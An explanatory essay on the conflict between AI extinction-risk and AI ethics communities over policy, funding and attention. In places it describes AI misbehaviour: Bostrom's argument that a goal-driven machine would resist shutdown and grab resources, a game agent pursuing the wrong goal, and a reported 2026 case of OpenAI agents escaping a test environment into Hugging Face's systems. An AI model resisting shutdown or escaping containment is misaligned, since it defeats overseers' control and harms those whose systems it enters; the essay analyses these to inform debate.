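# Extinction risk and AI ethics: where the two communities conflict over policy, money and attention

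## The two communities and how their quarrel became public

Two groups of researchers, funders and advocates warn about artificial intelligence (AI), and they have been arguing with each other for several years. One is concerned mainly with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The other is concerned mainly with present harms from AI systems, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and the abuse of labour. Most people call the first group "AI safety" and the second "AI ethics", but "extinction-risk community" is a clearer name for the first.

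### The AI ethics community

AI ethics researchers study what existing systems do to people. The mathematician Olle Häggström lists biased algorithms, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use among their usual subjects in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), the field grew out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the academic study of how science and society shape each other. It gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented damage.

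The main academic venues for AI ethics research are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which both date from 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counted 1,775 papers in their proceedings up to July 2025. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of the field's non-profits, such as the Algorithmic Justice League. Technology companies have also been important employers in the field, but this arrangement went badly wrong at Google.

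The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, for example, became known for a co-authored study showing that facial recognition was less accurate at identifying women and people of colour, so anyone who relied on it could end up discriminating against them. The finding required no assumptions about future machines, because the systems already existed and could be tested, and the people their errors would affect were already alive.

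### The extinction-risk community

Extinction-risk researchers ask what happens once an AI system is capable enough to rival humanity for control. Their central technical problem is alignment, or making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The worry has roots in mid-twentieth-century control theory, but its modern form owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the field's consolidation to the mid-2010s, about when AI ethics also took shape.

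Much of the extinction-risk community's money, and many of its recruits, came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, which gives them a strong reason to focus on extinction. Relying on a few donors was risky. The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had set up, collapsed in November 2022 when he lost his fortune.

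AI safety's typical institutions are non-profits, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, and teams inside the companies that build the most capable models. Universities matter less than they do for AI ethics. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, describes a community that built its own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for safety papers to compare with ethics papers but found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone, so they had to gather many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

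The best-known work from this side is a theoretical argument. Bostrom set it out in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), building on earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and Häggström gives a compact version. The argument distinguishes a machine's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, from instrumental goals, which are steps towards it. The first claim is that almost any final goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. The second is that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. A sufficiently clever paperclip-maker would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then make no paperclips, and a reason to acquire resources, because it could use them to make more. Together, these claims imply that a machine could be dangerous without malice,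 merely because its makers got the goal slightly wrong. Häggström concedes that the argument is not a mathematical theorem, but he thinks it has stood up well to criticism.

For years it was hard to do much more than argue about AI safety. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he had stayed away from the alignment movement because it had neither experiments nor a rigorous mathematical theory to show when it was wrong. He changed his mind when systems like GPT-3 appeared, because researchers could now try out safety measures on a real model.

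### Loose labels

None of these names is very good. Longtermism is a position in moral philosophy, so "ethics" hardly distinguishes its critics from its adherents. "Safety" is worse, because it could reasonably describe the concerns of both communities. In 2017, for example, a Palestinian man was arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them", which could reasonably be called a safety failure. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. This definition would include all or nearly all of AI ethics. They also point out that it doesn't fit well with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

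The other common pair of names, "near-term" for the ethicists' concerns and "long-term" for extinction, has become misleading. In 2020 the most respected forecast, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. Häggström observed that by June 2024 estimates were often under ten years, and he proposed dropping the terminology because an event that leading experts expect within the decade is not long-term. "Near-term" is also inaccurate because, as Bristow and colleagues point out, discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future. They add that "near-term" can sound like an accusation of short-sightedness and "long-term" like self-praise.

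Many people also belong to both groups, or to neither. Häggström has tried to work in both, though he says his heart is mostly on the safety side. The newer International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference for both groups. Bo and colleagues recruited there for a survey of 93 researchers, and sorted them by the kind of work they do (technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative) because some disciplines fit in neither camp. Bristow and colleagues call the split a "false binary". That seems too strong, at least for the research literature. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found only fragile connections between the fields in a network of over 6,000 papers.

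### From Google to the one-sentence statement

The first public rupture came on 2 December 2020, when Gebru, by then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. The conflict concerned not extinction but a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about large language models, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text. MIT Technology Review summarised a draft in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Gebru and her co-authors warned about the models' environmental and financial costs, and about training data too vast for anyone to check for racist or sexist language. They also thought the models drew research effort away from systems that might actually understand language, and that people could easily use the models' fluent text to deceive.

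Accounts of her exit differ. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's bar for publication and that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday, and the company cut off her email before she got back. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. The company said she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data (Fortune, 2021). A source told Axios that she had been searching company emails for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021).

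The extinction-risk community was not involved in this fight between researchers and their employer. But the fight left a grievance among ethicists, who felt that raising ethical problems could get someone fired. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that companies punished people for raising these problems and then invested in, or at least paid lip service to, the fear of extinction.

By August 2022 the division was well enough known for the journalist Kelsey Piper (2022) to describe it to Vox's general readership in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. That November Aaronson, who was on leave at OpenAI, gave the lecture already mentioned to an effective altruist club at the University of Texas. He told them that AI ethics and AI alignment were communities that "despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts in the Monty Python film. He thought politics made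 it worse, because the ethicists were almost all on the left and the alignment people were often centrists or libertarians. He had been working on the subject for only five months, but the joke stuck. Häggström considers it exaggerated and also too symmetrical, since in his reading the demands that the other side give up public attention come overwhelmingly from ethicists. He leans towards safety himself, so he is not a neutral judge.

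On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Within a week it had over 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed, and the total eventually reached 31,810.

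The letter was only partly about extinction. Its signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but they also asked about propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs, and called for watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm that AI causes. The first work cited in their first footnote was "Stochastic Parrots". The ethicists were still not persuaded, and several replied that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected the damage that the industry was already doing.

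The second document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence released on 30 May. Its signatories wanted the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, as well as the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The organisers said the sentence was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and in their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) they also called it crucial to address the harms people were already feeling. Some signatories came from the ethics side of the supposed divide, including Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, and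 Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who has since co-written the study of the two fields' papers cited above.

### Two kinds of conflict

The letter's signatories wanted people to stop training certain models, and one could object that stopping would be harmful. The statement proposes no measure. Its signatories wanted extinction placed near the top of the world's list of worries, and the natural objection is that this would leave less room for other worries. These are separate objections, though people often make them together.

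The two communities conflict over policy when one wants a measure that the other thinks would do harm. One example is a law against publishing the most capable open-weight models, whose developers release the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Someone afraid of catastrophe may want this law because nobody can recall a model once it is published. People who work on accountability may object that it would shut out independent researchers and leave the technology to a handful of large companies.

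Resource rivalry means that money or attention gained by one community is lost to the other. If a foundation has ten million dollars a year for AI work and gives six million to alignment, four million is left for people who audit hiring software. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the whole divide roughly this way, as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention and funding. Häggström also sees this competition as the most salient part of the quarrel, but he points out that it need not be real. The budget in the example is fixed by assumption, but alarm about one danger might persuade donors and journalists to take AI more seriously in general, and then both communities could gain.

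The distinction between a rivalry over funding and a conflict over policy matters because the remedies differ. A bigger budget can end a rivalry over funding, but it doesn't resolve a policy conflict and may just help each side hire better lobbyists. Evidence about one also doesn't show whether the other exists, since two groups could draw on separate funds and still want incompatible laws, or agree on every clause of a bill and still compete for the same grant.

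A third disagreement, over how likely extinction is, contributes to the other two. Bristow and colleagues regard it as arguably one of the root differences. Extinction-risk researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems nobody can control, while ethicists tend to think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Suppose one person puts the danger at one in ten and another at practically zero. The first sees strict rules for the largest models as a small burden for the protection they offer. The second sees only the burden, and is apt to regard every dollar spent on alignment as wasted and perhaps to question the motives of those asking for it. Agreeing on the probability would help a great deal, but it probably would not end the dispute, because the two communities' values differ too. Bristow and colleagues associate the extinction-risk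 agenda with protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the ethics agenda with a special duty to those who are worst off now.

Yet both groups distrust technology companies' commitment to responsible AI and support many of the same proposals for regulation. Are the two fields as a whole in conflict, or do only parts of them disagree over specific laws and sources of funding?

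## The view that talk of extinction harms work on present damage

Many AI ethicists think that warnings about extinction hurt people whom AI systems are already harming, even when nobody attaches a policy to the warnings. They give four reasons, often together. They say that such talk uses up attention and money (the distraction argument), lets companies shape the rules in their own favour (capture), implies that people who are suffering now should wait their turn (deferral), and descends from eugenics (ideology). It is possible to accept one of these arguments and reject the other three.

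### The reply to the pause letter

Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" answered the pause letter on 31 March 2023 through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" turned readers towards hypothetical risks and away from harms that were already happening. Companies were exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media was spreading, and a few people were gathering too much power. They said the letter addressed none of this, which was a bit harsh, because its signatories had asked about propaganda and legal liability, though they hadn't mentioned the exploited workers.

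They also argued that people who imagine a mind behind the text will trust it too much, and will tend to blame the machine for what it produces rather than the company that built it.

Gebru and her co-authors wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products do. The letter's signatories had written that unelected tech leaders should not make the decisions about AI. Gebru and her co-authors agreed, but added that AI academics should not make them either, since many depended on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants facing automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering models' outputs.

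### Distraction

The distraction argument is the best known of the four. In May 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise science fiction presented as science and to concentrate on today's problems. In June *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, concluding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price and Connelly 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). If researchers who uncover harms have as few resources as Gebru told The Markup, losing even a little would hurt them.

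None of this explains how worrying about one danger reduces work on another. Four AI researchers did try to explain it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema, give an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments pass a limited number of laws a year, academics can study a limited number of problems, and funders have to choose.
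2. People take cues from each other about what to worry about, so a frightening enough topic can draw everyone's attention at once.
3. Extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely, and there would be clear warning signs before it became likely.
4. Surveillance, biased decisions and manipulation are already happening, and researchers have documented them and proposed remedies.
5. So making extinction a global priority would take effort away from problems where it would do more good.

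The argument depends mostly on the claim that extinction is unlikely. Richards and colleagues dispute the common assumption that more intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones. Plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by changing the atmosphere, and many of the species that died out were presumably more intelligent than plants. When one species does destroy another, it generally competes for the same resources, hunts it or alters its habitat. They think AI on its own can do none of these. People supply its chips and electricity, so a superintelligent AI that killed them would lose what it needs to operate, at least until machines ran the mines, factories and shipping. It could kill on a large scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but someone would have to give it that control. Richards and colleagues call such steps "checkpoints", because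 people would see each one coming and could intervene.

Some critics of extinction talk anticipate the objection that a machine might persuade people to do physical work for it. They reply that the best preparation is to fight the AI-assisted fraud and manipulation that exists now.

They then consider the objection that extinction would be so bad that even a remote chance deserves priority. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument would justify almost anything. By contrast, humanity spends relatively little on deflecting asteroids, because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

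The comparison with Pascal's wager works against anyone who relies on infinities, but not against someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten, because people ordinarily take precautions at those odds. Price and Connelly make a related complaint about Nature. They argue that an influential journal has a duty to consider the consequences of being wrong, and that its editors did not. The distraction argument therefore depends on the old disagreement over how likely extinction is, and anyone who thinks it fairly likely will see diverting attention to it as the purpose of raising the alarm.

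Richards and colleagues also claim an asymmetry: giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but the reverse is not true. Finite attention alone can't establish this, because an hour that a legislator spends on hiring software is an hour not spent on rogue AI, and vice versa. Richards and colleagues also need to show that work on present harms reduces the risk of extinction. That is plausible for tools against manipulation, which would be useful against both scammers and a superintelligence, but much less plausible for audits of hiring software.

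Their conclusion is also more modest than the essay's title. They want some research on extinction to continue and concede that the subject draws politicians' attention to AI safety, but they reject putting it on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Their remaining argument is that money and lawmaking are limited, which nobody seriously disputes, and a prediction that talk of extinction will crowd out work on present damage. Whether it has done so should be judged by evidence about news coverage, laws and grants.

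### Capture

Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Atlantic that talk of existential risk and the singularity distracts from regulation today, which is what really scares AI companies. The previous argument is also about distraction, but in this one the companies benefit from it and may even intend it.

Critics note that the heads of AI companies are among those who warn most loudly of extinction, and argue that such warnings are also a way to advertise how powerful their products are. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme. On this view, lawmakers who believe the story turn to the companies for advice because they assume nobody else understands the technology, and the companies then steer them towards rules about future superintelligence and away from rules about what they sell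 now. An essay in Scientific American accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports for this purpose.

Gebru's version is more about liability. She told The Markup that describing software in human terms lets companies give up their responsibility for building safe systems. According to Time, she also sees the image of a sentient machine as part of an effort to hide the poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, on whom the industry depends.

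The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also warned of regulatory capture. He said in 2023, as Fortune reported, that the regulation extinction-risk advocates wanted could create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. He concluded that everyone should build AI as fast as possible, which is almost the opposite of what Kak and Gebru want. Andreessen fears heavy rules that only large companies can afford to follow, while Gebru fears that companies will escape rules altogether, so evidence for one fear may well count against the other.

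Many people who warn about extinction don't run AI companies. *Can Humanity Survive AI* recounts that Hinton resigned from Google to speak more freely, and Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, count more than 100 AI professors among the signatories of the one-sentence statement. Professors can take industry money too, and Whittaker, the head of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, has portrayed Hinton as an investor in many AI start-ups. But it is hard to see the statement as a company project when so many academics signed it.

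In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition counts against the claim that companies raise the alarm to obtain burdensome laws that keep out rivals. It fits Gebru's version much better, because a company that wants to police itself would oppose such a bill.

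Finally, a claim that suits a company can still be true. Richards and colleagues want much less talk of extinction, but they think most of the researchers raising the alarm are sincere.

The capture claim therefore does not explain why people worry about extinction, but it is much more useful as a warning about particular proposals. When a company offers to help write the rules, it is sensible to ask who will run the oversight body, who will pay for it and whether a court can enforce its decisions. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while trying to catch up with Airbus. AI companies are under at least as much competitive pressure.

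### Deferral

Whittaker organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones, and left the company in 2019. She says Google forced her out, and Google says she chose to go. When Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, he told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker replied that Hinton could call present harms less than existential because they did not threaten his own existence, and that these harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers.

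Whittaker put the argument most clearly in remarks that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that AI already threatens the existence of many people with little power, and that those who call only extinction existential are implicitly asking everyone to wait until the most privileged are also in danger before treating a risk as big enough to care about. Mitchell, one of the two leaders Google had dismissed from its ethics team, had said much the same about the pause letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

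The argument depends on using "existential" in two senses. Losing a job or a home to a faulty system can wreck somebody's life, but extinction would kill everyone, including the low-wage workers Whittaker has in mind. They have as much interest in preventing it as anyone else. The two documents of 2023 didn't call for delaying work on present harms, and the organisers of the one-sentence statement said it was crucial to address those harms as well. The Nature editors did call for a delay, telling people worried about extinction to stop talking about it for now. The criticism applies better to Hinton's remark on CNN, because he ranked his own concern above Gebru's.

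A better complaint in the same interviews is about how people behaved. Whittaker said that Hinton did not publicly support the employees who raised concerns when Google was retaliating against them. Mitchell told Fortune she was upset that he had not used his position at Google to speak up, especially after Gebru's departure. Whittaker argues that warnings only work if it is safe to give them, and that people who keep quiet while colleagues lose their jobs tacitly accept an environment that punishes warnings. Extinction-risk researchers should find this persuasive, since they need company employees to be willing to speak up about dangerous models.

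The demand for a wider public say over AI evidently also does not depend on thinking that extinction is a fantasy. The political theorist Landemore (2026) takes the danger of powerful AI seriously, and in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* she proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, decide how fast the most capable systems should develop.

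### Ideology

In their March 2023 statement, Gebru and her co-authors called longtermism a dangerous ideology and objected to a footnote in the pause letter that listed eugenics as merely "potentially catastrophic". Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this into a full historical argument in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve humans beyond their present limits, and Gebru and Torres think the other six are closely connected to this idea.

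*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizes Gebru and Torres's argument linking eugenics to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do more or less any intellectual task. The first eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, and the communities that grew up around it kept some of the old attitudes, including an obsession with IQ. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have put tens of billions of dollars into them, and Gebru and Torres argue that the ideas motivated much of the push for AGI. Supporters of AGI predict paradise if it shares human values and doom if it doesn't, which Gebru and Torres treat as two parts of the same outlook. They conclude that the race to build AGI carries on eugenic ideals,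 and that the people running it use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

Even if the history is correct, Bostrom's argument that a machine with a slightly wrong goal would resist being switched off has no premise about eugenics, so the history doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. Origins would matter somewhat if people believed in the danger only because their friends and funders did, since outsiders would then have a reason to discount their confidence. But Hinton and Bengio joined the extinction-risk community late, after long careers in machine learning, so this explanation doesn't fit them well.

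The bundle is also too broad to explain much about why people want to pause AI development or speed it up, because it includes people on both sides. Jaiswal's list of billionaires who share at least part of the outlook includes Tallinn, whose institute published the pause letter, and Andreessen, who calls the extinction-risk position "non-scientific" and wants to go faster. Gebru and Torres concede that many people working on AGI don't hold these views, which makes the historical link less informative about any particular researcher.

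Their engineering argument is more convincing. Nobody can design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not be used for. They would rather researchers built systems for defined tasks, with safety procedures suited to those tasks. This argument does not involve Galton, and plenty of people who fear extinction could agree with it.

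### After the summer of 2026

In 2023 critics could reasonably ask why AI leaders kept developing it if they were so frightened. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), wrote that industry leaders who really believed in imminent extinction should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Richards and colleagues drew a similar inference from the fact that most AI researchers were still at work.

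By September 2026 some of those leaders were asking to slow down. That summer a swarm of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, had escaped from a closed test environment and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Then an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning, and Amodei published a plan for slowing down, which Altman and Musk endorsed. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes the plan's main proposals as independent evaluators with employee-like access to the companies, common safety standards and international agreements.

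Gebru still held this view in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast on 1 October, where she described what was actually happening as "regulatory capture". She said Musk, Altman and Amodei were selling faulty and unreliable systems as superintelligent, and lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she also thinks politicians now act on press releases instead of asking mathematicians what a technical result means, and that bills are badly drafted because the time between a company's announcement and a bill in Congress keeps shrinking. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that she told CNN that talk of autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from discrimination and corporate power.

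The AI researcher Sara Hooker, formerly of Google and now a co-founder of the company Adaption, was also unpersuaded. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* she asked for evidence, and recalled that Altman had once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, though it now seems quaint. She also asked why company leaders did not act on their fears when they controlled the technology. Anthropic had done so to some extent, pausing some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a slowdown agreed among a few large companies lets them set the pace for everyone else, which she expects to create unequal access. By then the capture claim also had supporters in government, including Vance, the US vice president, who said the companies' requests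 for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Ramos, a former UNESCO official who worked on its recommendation on AI ethics, is less dismissive. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, she welcomes his appeal because she thinks companies need more time to consider what they release. But she asks who would choose the embedded evaluators, and suspects that the plan could head off government regulation just as pressure for it was growing. She would prefer enforceable duties like those in California's AI law. Her position easily accommodates worries about both catastrophe and regulatory capture, and is probably the most defensible one for a critic of the companies.

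The Hugging Face break-in made one part of the 2023 case out of date, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely. AI agents acting outside their makers' control were no longer hypothetical. The agents had also damaged an identifiable company, which raises the questions about accountability, liability and redress that Ramos wants answered and that ethicists have been asking for years.

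## The view that extinction risk should come first

Most people who rank extinction above present harms do not think that biased software or exploited workers are unimportant. Their claim is about the next dollar and the next researcher, which they think would do more good if they went towards stopping AI from killing everyone. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can build an AI system that is able to overpower humanity, and they may do so soon.
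2. The system's goals may not match human ones.
3. If it pursued those goals against human resistance, humanity could lose everything, permanently.
4. Few people are working to prevent this, given how much there is to lose.
5. Extra effort generally does the most good where the possible loss is large and few people are already at work.
6. So preventing extinction should have first claim on extra effort.

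Häggström defends the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude local search, so it would be strange if it had found the best possible design. He adds that engineers can use the brain as a template. To support "soon", he points to the shrinking forecasts and argues that progress could become much faster once AI systems can do AI research as well as people.

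The second premise is Bostrom's argument about slightly wrong goals. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, gives an example from an experiment. Researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the model still played competently but headed for the right-hand end. This did no damage, because they could switch it off or retrain it. A much more capable system might work out that being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal.

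The claim that few people work on the problem is the one most likely to go out of date, since money and recruits can arrive quickly. Ethicists can make the same claim about their own field. The argument also assumes that more work would help. If alignment were hopeless, or if companies would solve it anyway because customers want products they can control, the size of the danger would be a poor reason to fund more work on it.

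Hinton's remark on CNN about Gebru's concerns sounded dismissive, but he made the comparison more carefully in a Rolling Stone article later in 2023, which Häggström quotes. There he called the replacement of humans by much smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed to be confronted urgently. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres quoted the comparison without its last 14 words, which were about urgency. Someone can believe that extinction risk should come first and still want much more spent on present harms.

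### Counting only people alive now

The priority argument doesn't depend on future generations, though critics often treat it as a product of longtermism. Human extinction would kill the roughly eight billion people alive today. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander advised effective altruists to tell non-philosophers that they and everyone they know might die, because this requires no controversial philosophy. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has become less keen on using it in public, partly because talk of people living thousands of years from now may make the danger sound less urgent.

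Shulman and Thornley try to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which is 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Since the world has fewer than nine billion, each person's chance of dying in one in the next decade is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or about 1%. That is ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

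They then consider a package of precautions that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. If it lowered the risk of global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit would be $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for a decade. The package passes a cost-benefit test even though the calculation leaves out people in other countries and future generations.

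Shulman and Thornley's argument is less convincing when applied to AI alone. Most of the money in their package is for protection against pandemics, and only up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Their figure of a tenth of a percentage point for the reduction in risk is a judgement. They defend it by saying that the package would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds that might, for all anyone knows, be this one. The result also depends heavily on Ord's risk estimates. If the first calculation is repeated with only his 10% estimate for AI, each person has roughly a 0.6% chance of being killed by AI in the next decade, several times the risk from cars. But in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of "superforecasters", people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, was a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. That is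 about 0.05% per decade, which is less than the risk from cars. Governments spend money on road safety, so even this risk would justify some precautions, but it would not obviously put AI first.

Shulman and Thornley also think that governments shouldn't act on longtermism even if it is true. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice now is worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation and never come out. Voters would not accept this, and governments can avoid it by counting only people alive now.

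Counting only people who already exist can lead to a conclusion that most people afraid of extinction would hate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die of something and a superintelligence might be able to help. He finds that, if only existing people count, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that giving extra weight to the worst off favors moving faster. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says he would not endorse this way of counting, all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

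Bostrom's paper leaves the case for alignment research mostly intact, since advanced AI needs to be safe however soon it is built. But the paper separates the claim that extinction risk deserves priority from the claim that people should slow AI down. Many people on both sides treat these as the same claim.

### Who tells whom to be quiet

Häggström found that calls for the other community to back away came overwhelmingly from ethicists, although when he began planning his 2024 essay he had expected to find both communities accusing each other of taking up all the attention. A writer in Science, for example, had complained that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". From the safety side he could find little more than the occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and comparisons like Hinton's. He says the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about ethicists' work, only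 about being told to stop their own.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Häggström read a selection of texts without counting anything, and the conversations are with people on the side he says he belongs to. The pattern may also have a fairly innocent explanation. Extinction risk was new to the headlines in 2023, and people whose subject has just started getting attention seldom complain about being crowded out. A famous scientist also doesn't need to tell AI ethics researchers to be quiet if he can go on CNN and say that their subject matters less than his.

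Some people on the extinction-risk side suspect that the distraction argument is really about status. Hardly anyone says that campaigning against drunk driving distracts from campaigning against speeding, because much the same people care about both. Extinction and algorithmic bias have different champions. On this theory, ethicists object because governments that act on extinction would seem to admit that Yudkowsky was right and Gebru was wrong, and people may then take Yudkowsky's friends more seriously about everything else and Gebru's less.

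This would help explain why the quarrel is so bitter when the two groups agree on so much. But nobody has tested it, and it applies equally to safety researchers, who also want to be proved right. For many of the critics, the explanation may be simpler: they don't think the risk is real. Whittaker called extinction risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and anyone who sees it that way will naturally consider it a distraction for Congress, no matter who raises it.

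Häggström's second and more serious accusation is that ethicists who want less talk of extinction rarely explain why the arguments for the risk are wrong, and that the explanations they do give fail under scrutiny. The example he presents as typical is a debate with the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum in which he was the opponent, so he is not well placed to judge who won. He also suggests that speakers who open every talk with a joke about the Terminator may come to believe that the subject is silly, and that people who see social problems as conflicts between the privileged and the marginalised may find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everybody. He admits this is the most speculative part of his essay. Even if he is right, it is not evidence that the danger is real, because people can also dismiss false claims for bad reasons.

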